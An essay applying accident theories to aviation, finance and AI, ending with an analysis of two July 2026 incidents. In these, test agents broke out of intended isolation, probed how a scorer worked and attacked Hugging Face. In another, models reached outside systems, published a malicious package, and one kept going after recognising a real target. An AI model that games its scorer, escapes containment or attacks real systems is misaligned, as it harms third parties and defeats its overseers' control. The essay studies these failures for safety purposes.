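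Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives a rate of 0.27 per million departures for the same two crashes by the end of 2025. The rate had fallen because the fleet had flown so much more.

### Hopkins's objection

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins doubts that Perrow's theory explains much. *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (Hopkins, 2001) argues that management failures, particularly in communicating information, readily explain even that accident. The warning memo that never left Babcock and Wilcox fits this account well. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are too vague to show which ones, and that it is of little use for policy. He goes further in *Issues in safety science*, concluding that the theory fails to explain any real accident.

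Perrow expected system accidents to be rare, so a shortage of cases is not in itself a problem for his theory. His later condition that everyone tried hard to be safe is more of a problem, because it could rule out every case, leaving no accident to count for or against the theory. The fire on the *Dauntless Colocotronis* still looks like a system accident, but a thorough inquiry into the ship's owners might have ruled it out too.

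Hopkins adds that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that an explanation based on management does this equally well. The Tempe crash supports Hopkins's point, since Uber's decisions take much of the blame off Rafaela Vasquez without any appeal to complexity. However, Perrow's motive does not make his theory false.

He also criticizes attempts to rescue the theory by adding interest groups and power, because he thinks these additions turn it into a different theory. Perrow's account of his career gives some support to this criticism. Perrow wrote in 2012 that he had long explained organizations mainly through power, but that Three Mile Island had seemed to him to need a different explanation. When he discussed later disasters, he mostly went back to blaming management.

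None of this refutes the argument that system accidents are inevitable. A type of accident can be possible in every nuclear plant and still be so rare that historians have no certain example. But if management failures cause nearly all the disasters, preventing those failures matters far more in practice.

### Organizations with few accidents

Perrow thought that a complex and tightly coupled system needs both decentralized and centralized control, and that an organization cannot fully provide both. Control has to be decentralized so that the people on the spot can improvise when parts of the system interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling also requires everyone to follow the same steps in the same order, which takes centralized control.

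Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organizations do prevent such accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations with good safety records, and called them high-reliability organizations. According to Haavik (2021) in *Debates and politics in safety science*, their answer was that leaders in these organizations set the aims and ground rules centrally, so that people lower down can make decisions without waiting for orders. In a crisis, control becomes more decentralized. These organizations also rely on redundancy, so that if one person misses a task, a colleague takes over.

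Roberts proposed a test for such an organization, which qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues find it hard to think of an organization that would fail this test, because most dangerous operations could go wrong at almost any moment. Passing is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule used for software tests, 30,000 flights without an accident support only the conclusion that the accident rate is below 100 per million flights, which is 14 times the MAX's rate before its grounding. The MAX fleet would probably have passed the test the day before the Lion Air crash.

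They also point out that the organizations in these studies had unusual advantages. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights in bad weather. The researchers themselves described people who knew "almost everything technical" about their work. NASA's engineers, by contrast, worked on a space shuttle with more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, or would do so if their backups also failed. At any time, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in effect that allowed the shuttle to fly with problems it had not fully resolved.

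If the safe organizations were loosely coupled all along, their records support Perrow. But this defence can become circular if people decide how tightly coupled an organization is after looking at its accident record. Perrow admitted that his own chart might be circular too. Leveson and colleagues complain that neither side has a way to settle the dispute. One side can cite every plane crash, and the other can cite the long decline in crashes.

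### Safer but more complex aircraft

That decline is the hardest evidence for Perrow to explain. AviationPros' *Global Air Travel Last Year* reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to fewer than 0.05 in a recent year, when large jets made 21.6 million flights and had one fatal accident. A single year can be unusually good, but the longer trend is similar. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate was 60 percent lower in the last decade than in the one before. That figure excludes the 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171, whose cause officials had not yet categorized; with it, the decline would be about 59 percent. For 2019, the year of the Ethiopian crash, the Dutch consultancy To70 counted 0.18 fatal accidents per million flights of large passenger aircraft, according to Claims Journal (2020).

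Aircraft became more complex over the same period, partly to make them safer. In *Accident Rates*, Airbus credits computers that keep pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits with a 91 percent cut in fatal losses of control, compared with the previous generation of aircraft. Airbus sells these aircraft, and they have also benefited from better training and weather forecasts, so the computers may account for only part of the cut. Even so, it is hard to argue that they did more harm than good.

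Perrow can answer that airlines mostly eliminated component failures. But if, per million flights, airliners have about 0.2 fatal accidents of every kind, they have at most 0.2 fatal system accidents. The theory can therefore mean that system accidents in aviation never quite stop, but not that they are common.

Differences in airline safety between countries are further evidence that organizations matter. A presentation published by NEXTOR (2019), an American aviation research group, estimates the risk of dying on a randomly chosen flight between 2008 and 2015 as 1 in 20 million in the richest countries, 1 in 7 million in advancing ones and 1 in a million in the least developed. Poorer countries may have older aircraft and worse airports, which would explain some of the gap. But airlines everywhere fly many of the same models, so a twentyfold difference is too large to attribute to the complexity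 of the aircraft.

Perrow has a better reply where a single accident would be intolerable. If a nuclear reactor has a serious accident once in 10,000 years on average, 400 reactors running for 25 years have a 63 percent chance of at least one. An airline passenger can accept a small risk of a crash that kills a few hundred people, but a society might reasonably refuse the same risk of a disaster that makes a region uninhabitable. Perrow concluded in 1984 that some systems, including existing nuclear plants, should be abandoned, and he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl happened two years later, and Fukushima in 2011. He blamed both on management, so his forecast came true through accidents that his theory doesn't cover. That may make little difference to someone deciding whether to build a reactor, since a meltdown does the same damage whether or not it could have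 been prevented.

### Perrow on the financial crisis

Perrow blamed the 2008 financial crisis on executives who knew the risks and ignored them, although the crisis resembled a system accident. Banks were linked by complicated products that few people understood, and losses on American mortgages spread through the world's markets within months. Perrow agreed that complexity and tight coupling helped the failures to spread.

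His evidence is the number and variety of the warnings. They came from the firms' own risk assessors, government agencies, the investor Warren Buffett and thousands of newspaper and magazine articles. Some hedge funds bet against firms that held many risky mortgages. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, bet against loans that it was selling to its own customers. Perrow also blames a 1999 change in United States law that let firms combine ordinary lending with investment. The country had made banks keep the two separate after the Great Depression, and this separation worked like a wall between two modules.

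Perrow had dismissed the warnings before Three Mile Island as clear only in hindsight, which is awkward for his charge against the financial executives. People predict financial crashes every year, and most of the predictions are wrong. But the two cases differ in how people acted on the warnings. The operators at Three Mile Island never received the memo, whereas Goldman Sachs risked its own money on the belief that the loans would fail. A bet is stronger evidence than an article because a mistaken bet loses money. However, every bet had someone on the other side, and some of those people presumably believed that the mortgages were sound, so the evidence supports Perrow's charge against the executives who knew, but not against everyone in the industry.

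### Normalization of deviance and drift into failure

Perrow treats accidents caused by mismanagement as preventable rather than inevitable. But if organizations cannot avoid mismanagement, these accidents are as inevitable as the ones he called normal.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, described how this can happen. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and engineers and managers gradually came to see it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers and managers were also reassured by the second O-ring behind the first, but both stiffened in the cold on the morning of the launch and failed.

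Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, describes a similar process that he calls drift into failure. In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific off California after the mechanism that sets the angle of its horizontal tail broke. A nut moved up and down a long screw, and without enough grease the screw wore away the nut's thread. When the type's predecessor entered service in the 1960s, its manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval then grew:

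| Year | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 |

The airline also let the time between wear checks grow from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. At the last check, in 1997, the wear was exactly at the permitted limit. After several shift changes and a second, more favourable measurement, the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing the part.

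Dekker argues that nobody broke a rule by extending these intervals and that each extension made sense to the people who approved it. The savings were immediate and easy to measure, but the loss of safety was invisible because the aircraft kept landing safely. He believes that every organization, including regulators, is under pressure to save money in this way.

This accident was preventable, even though the pressure may well be inevitable. The intervals were in writing, and anyone who compared the latest one with the original recommendation would have seen that it had grown about eightfold. Part of that growth came in one large step in 1996, when the interval rose by about 59 percent because the airline began to count in months and dropped the limit on flight hours. The wear measurements could also have exposed the danger, but nobody required mechanics to keep a record of them. The recovered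 screw showed no sign of adequate greasing at the previous interval, which suggests that someone missed a task even under the relaxed schedule.

Dekker's example also comes from an airline that crashed. To judge how often drift ends in disaster, we would need to know how many airlines stretched their intervals and later shortened them, or had good reason to stretch them. Drift only partly describes the automation disasters. Vasquez's 73 uneventful laps and Knight's seven years without trouble from the broken counter resemble it, but Boeing's enlargement of MCAS and Uber's removal of the second operator were single decisions, and someone could have tested their effects at the time.

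### Hindsight bias

To judge whether people should have prevented an accident, an investigator has to set aside the knowledge that it happened, which is difficult. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 percent on average. Readers who had been told that the British won put it at about 57 percent, although the rest of the passage was the same. When Fischhoff told readers that a different outcome had occurred, they raised their estimates of that outcome instead.

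A shift of this size could make a danger that seemed unlikely before the accident look like one that managers should have expected. Dekker makes the same complaint about accident reports, in which gaps in a company's defences look obvious even though nobody inside had noticed them. Evidence from before the accident can limit the bias, but some kinds do so better than others.

| Evidence | Example | Weakness |
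|---|---|---|
| A rule already in force | The SEC's requirement for automatic limits on orders | The rule may be vague |
| A test result | The Boeing pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond | One result may be untypical |
| A recorded pattern | The 18 Uber operators who broke the ban on phones | Similar companies may have had the same pattern and no crash |
| A precaution in use elsewhere | Knight's trading group with automatic shutdowns | It may not suit the other system |
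| A warning | The Boeing engineer's question about a single sensor | It may have been one of thousands |

Warnings need the most care, because investigators look for the one that came true. Suppose a manufacturer's engineers raise 1,000 concerns in a year and one describes a later crash. Once the crash has happened, an investigator can find that concern in an afternoon, but a manager would have had to pick it out of the 1,000 beforehand. A fairer method is to mix it with a random sample of the others and ask engineers who don't know about the crash to rank them. If they rank it near the top, the manager should have acted on it, but if they rank it in the middle, it is weak evidence of neglect.

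Proving that an accident was preventable also doesn't show which measures will prevent the next one. Hopkins points out that inquiries exist to make recommendations, yet a recommendation needs evidence from outside the accident. Comparing the two vanes would probably have saved both MAX aircraft. But engineers can't tell whether such a comparison makes flying safer overall without also knowing how often it will switch off a function the pilots need, and the two crashes don't show this.

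## What the three disasters imply for AI

None of the three disasters involved a general-purpose AI model, so they are limited evidence about the risks of such models. But they support four narrow inferences, about requirements, human supervisors, growing authority and emergency stops. Two incidents that AI companies disclosed in July 2026 help test them.

### Earlier attempts to apply accident theory to AI

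*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes rating an AI system before it fails. Engineers score the coupling around the AI component and the complexity of its interactions from 1 to 5. Like Perrow's chart, the scores depend on judgement, as the paper acknowledges. Engineers also estimate the worst damage the AI could do by imagining a hostile person in control of it. Williams and Yampolskiy expect AI to make system accidents more common because operators will understand their systems less well. They also wrote that researchers usually took no precautions against an AI escaping from its test environment because nobody believed existing systems could, an observation that has dated quickly.

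In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mistake good test scores for safety, which also depends on the people, incentives and organizations around the model. (AUC is a common score for how well a model separates two groups, such as harmful and harmless outputs.) They use the MAX as an example of bad incentives. They write that Boeing presented MCAS's successful use in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for the airliner, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

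They are less clear about foresight. They call it a misconception that disasters come from inherently unforeseeable interactions, but later attribute system failures to "unforeseen interactions" and cite Perrow. Both can be true if someone could have foreseen the interactions but did not, but an investigator has to show that for each accident.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the gradual acceptance of danger that Vaughan found at NASA. They describe four mechanisms:

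| Mechanism | Example from a past disaster | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Boeing modified the 737 to compete with a new Airbus | Companies and countries race to build better models |
| False assurance from success | Shuttles kept returning with damaged O-rings | Models pass tests and enter use without a catastrophe |
| Structural secrecy | Warnings did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
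| Weakened oversight | The FAA relied on Boeing's employees | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The MAX is a good example of weak oversight but a poor one of gradual drift, because Boeing enlarged MCAS in a single decision. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks, but the evidence suggests that different people knew different parts of them. Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no proof that AI companies are drifting, because the same facts could show organizations learning under difficult conditions.

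The three disasters suggest a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. Changes to a company's safety policies should follow new information about safety if it is learning, and moves by competitors if it is drifting. The test is useful, although a rival's accident could count as both.

### Two incidents in July 2026

Both incidents began with tests of how well AI models can break into computers. Companies run these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and they switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability. The models acted as agents, meaning they chose and carried out long series of actions without a person directing each one.

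OpenAI had intended to keep its agents apart from one another and off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents had instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

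The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. They soon found a way to produce the answers, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents obtained their answers.

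After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

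### No complete requirement to check against

Knight's router was supposed to stop when an order was full, so investigators could say that it had failed. They often cannot judge a trained model this way, because its engineers do not write the rules that produce its answers. The engineers choose examples or tasks and a measure of success, and an automatic process adjusts the model until it scores well.

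Engineers can still set a target, but that target may not determine how to classify a single error. Suppose a car's software must recognize 999 out of 1,000 pedestrians. If it misses one, it meets the requirement, even though the car may have killed the person it missed.

The measure of success can also be wrong. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped decide which patients needed extra care, using past spending on healthcare as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had spent less for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A model can predict spending perfectly and still be unfit for deciding who needs extra care.

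OpenAI's agents present a similar problem. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that earlier training had reinforced attempts to look for hidden files and probe the limits of the tools. The agents were pursuing the requirement if it was to get a high score, but not if it was to solve the task honestly, which the training had not measured well enough.

Because of this, Leveson's question of whether a part met its requirements is hard to answer for the model but not for the system around it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both required their test environments to keep models off the internet, and the environments failed to do so.

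The parallel with MCAS is only partial. Boeing wrote requirements for MCAS, though some were wrong, and engineers could reproduce its response to a given sensor reading. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its behaviour can change with its instructions, its tools or further training. A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular setting. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during a test could fall by a factor of more than 100.

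Kroll and colleagues think developers stopped writing careful requirements partly because they assumed that machine learning was entirely new. This criticism is fair for developers of a pedestrian detector, which has one purpose. It is harder to apply to a model that people can use for almost anything, although its developer can still limit what it may access.

### Supervisors who have to react in time

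Boeing, Uber and Knight all relied on people to limit the harm when an automated system went wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy list four factors that affect whether people can do this: how long it takes for harm to occur, how visible the problem is, how attentive people are and whether they can correct it. The table applies these factors to the three disasters and to OpenAI's test.

| Case | Delay | Visibility | Attention | Means of correction |
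|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Seconds to minutes | Poor, because other alarms obscured the problem | Divided among too many tasks | Trim, then the cutout switches |
| Tempe | Seconds | Good | Poor | The brakes |
| Knight | Under a second to pass its risk limit | Partial | Good once trading began | Disconnecting the router |
| OpenAI's test | Days | Good for anyone reading the agents' records | Poor, because the usual monitors were not running | Stopping the test |

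People had a means of correction in all three disasters, so having an off switch is weak evidence that supervision will work. Supervision works only if all four conditions hold at once. If each held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, supervision would succeed only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

A company that relies on a supervisor is claiming that the supervisor helps keep the system safe. It can test this claim by introducing a realistic fault, with the alarms and distractions that would accompany it, and measuring how long people take to respond.

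Kroll and colleagues apply Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone to AI. For example, a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice may take the blame for the chatbot's mistake. They also cite the Tempe crash, but they wrongly call Herzberg a bicyclist, when she was walking her bicycle across the road.

The comparison fails because people overseeing AI have far more work to check. A flight crew supervises one aircraft, but spending ten minutes on each of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would take one person almost 12 years of full-time work. Even METR's investigators had to leave much of their reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

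Companies will therefore have to use automated monitors, and those need testing too. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the calculation after the attack and had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the investigation. A test on a kind of misbehaviour the monitor's designers had not seen would be more convincing.

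### Authority that grows

Boeing reassessed MCAS after expanding it, but left the cockpit alarms out of the assessment. A new assessment is useful only if it examines what the change made more dangerous.

As AI models become more capable, the danger can grow even if the equipment around them stays the same. An accidental internet connection matters little until a model is able to exploit it. Anthropic, which has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, now says that a test with only fictional targets may look low-risk when it is not, because a capable agent is a substantial threat by itself. The method that Williams and Yampolskiy proposed in 2021 might have revealed this earlier, since an engineer who imagined a skilled attacker inside the test environment would have checked every connection to the outside.

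Someone at Boeing decided to let MCAS move the stabilizer further, and that decision could have prompted a full review. AI developers have a less clear signal that they should reassess the hazards, because a model's abilities emerge from training and are not set by an engineer. Developers may discover those abilities only by testing the model, which is itself the dangerous step. They therefore need to reassess the hazards before they test each more capable model, as well as before they release it.

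Aviation also has a certification system that AI lacks. Although the FAA relied on Boeing, it still had to approve the MAX before the company could sell it. Barkett and colleagues compare this arrangement to the safety policies of AI companies. If anything, the comparison is generous to AI, because the companies decide for themselves what their policies require. The paper recommends evaluators who do not depend on developers for money or access, and new evidence of safety for each more capable model.

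### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced a security alert to agents exchanging messages during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded a service they shared. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages.

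OpenAI staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The responders in June had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would have required them to stop the test if the alert had counted as severe enough. A 30-minute limit is short compared with an attack that developed over days, but Knight would have needed a much faster response. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic for severe problems.

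Anthropic acted faster once it knew of a problem. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its reviewers found the first suspicious records, a day before they had identified all three incidents. By contrast, Macrae reports that Uber's vehicle operators and other staff could not halt the test programme when they saw a safety problem.

The people who can stop a system also need permission to do so when it is inconvenient. Kroll and colleagues describe how large internet companies handle a similar conflict between keeping a service running and adding features. Managers agree beforehand how much downtime a service may have, and they delay new features once the service exceeds that limit. They can usually override the limit, but they must then justify doing so. An AI company could likewise agree beforehand which events will end a test.

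Relying on the model to stop itself would be unwise. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the newest of the three models worked out that its target was real and stopped. In all four of its runs, the oldest model also recognized that its target was real but continued anyway. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, so it is weak evidence that newer models are safer.

Stopping an AI system is easiest to justify during a test, when the main loss is time. If a hospital depends on a model, suddenly switching it off could harm patients, so the hospital needs another way to do the work. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. Ending the test would not have removed Anthropic's malicious package from the systems that had downloaded it.

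### Organizational error or unanticipated interaction

The four questions give different answers for the two incidents:

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did several parts fail independently? | Yes, though one misunderstanding explains both the open connection and the false instructions | Yes |
| Did anyone anticipate the interaction, or could someone have done so? | A check of the connection would have revealed the danger | In part, and staff had seen early signs of it |
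| Could the operators understand events in time? | They did not notice them until July | They understood part of the problem in June but did not detect the attack itself until it was over |
| Were those responsible trying hard to be safe? | Probably, but they left out basic checks | Uncertain, because some staff knew of a danger and leaders reportedly did not |

Anthropic's case is simpler, because the result was predictable without a theory of complex systems. Anthropic had instructed a model to attack and left it able to reach real targets. Bad luck played some part, since one fictional company had the same name as a real website. But Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have checked the connections beforehand and monitored the runs in real time. It calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the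 software around the model and alignment means making a model act as its developers intend. This explanation is mostly right, though it is also the more convenient one for a company that sells the model. It does not fully explain why a model continued after identifying its target as real.

The attack on Hugging Face is more plausibly a system accident. It combined impossible tasks, a shared service with unknown flaws, a false assumption about the scorer, and agents that divided work among themselves. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it an "absolutely wild incident". Her surprise is evidence that outside experts had not expected the attack, but OpenAI had information they lacked.

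That information weakens the claim, because an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and responders saw the messages again in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company could have recognized that agents had broken out of their intended isolation without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. If the attack had come in early May, before anyone had seen these signs, it might have qualified as a system accident. Because it came in July, after the warnings, it was mainly an organizational error, even though the agents cooperated in a new way.

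OpenAI prefers a broader diagnosis. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company considers the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security. This adds the model to the list of failed parts, and each diagnosis leads to different changes:

| Diagnosis | Changes at Anthropic | Changes at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational error | Agree with the partner on who checks each connection, and monitor the runs | Use existing monitors in internal tests, and decide who must report and stop unauthorized activity |
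| Unanticipated interaction | Assume that isolation will sometimes fail, and tell the model which targets are allowed | Give agents fewer shared services, and limit what one breach can reach |
| Faulty model | Train models to stop when a target may be real | Train models to report impossible tasks and distrust instructions from other agents |

The companies have announced some changes from each row, which is sensible because more than one diagnosis can be correct. The organizational changes deserve priority because they do not depend on predicting what the next model will do. Fixes for specific triggers, such as impossible tasks, do depend on that. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Removing the impossible tasks would have made this attack less likely, but a different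 obstacle might lead to the next one.

The evidence for these judgements comes largely from the companies. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and studied the agents' behaviour, but not the company's investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says the report mentions anything important that was removed.

METR now wants independent investigations to look for root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the investigations could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wants investigators to have the NTSB's access and editorial independence, by law if necessary. Such an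 investigator could ask the staff on call on 27 June what they knew and why they thought the test could continue.
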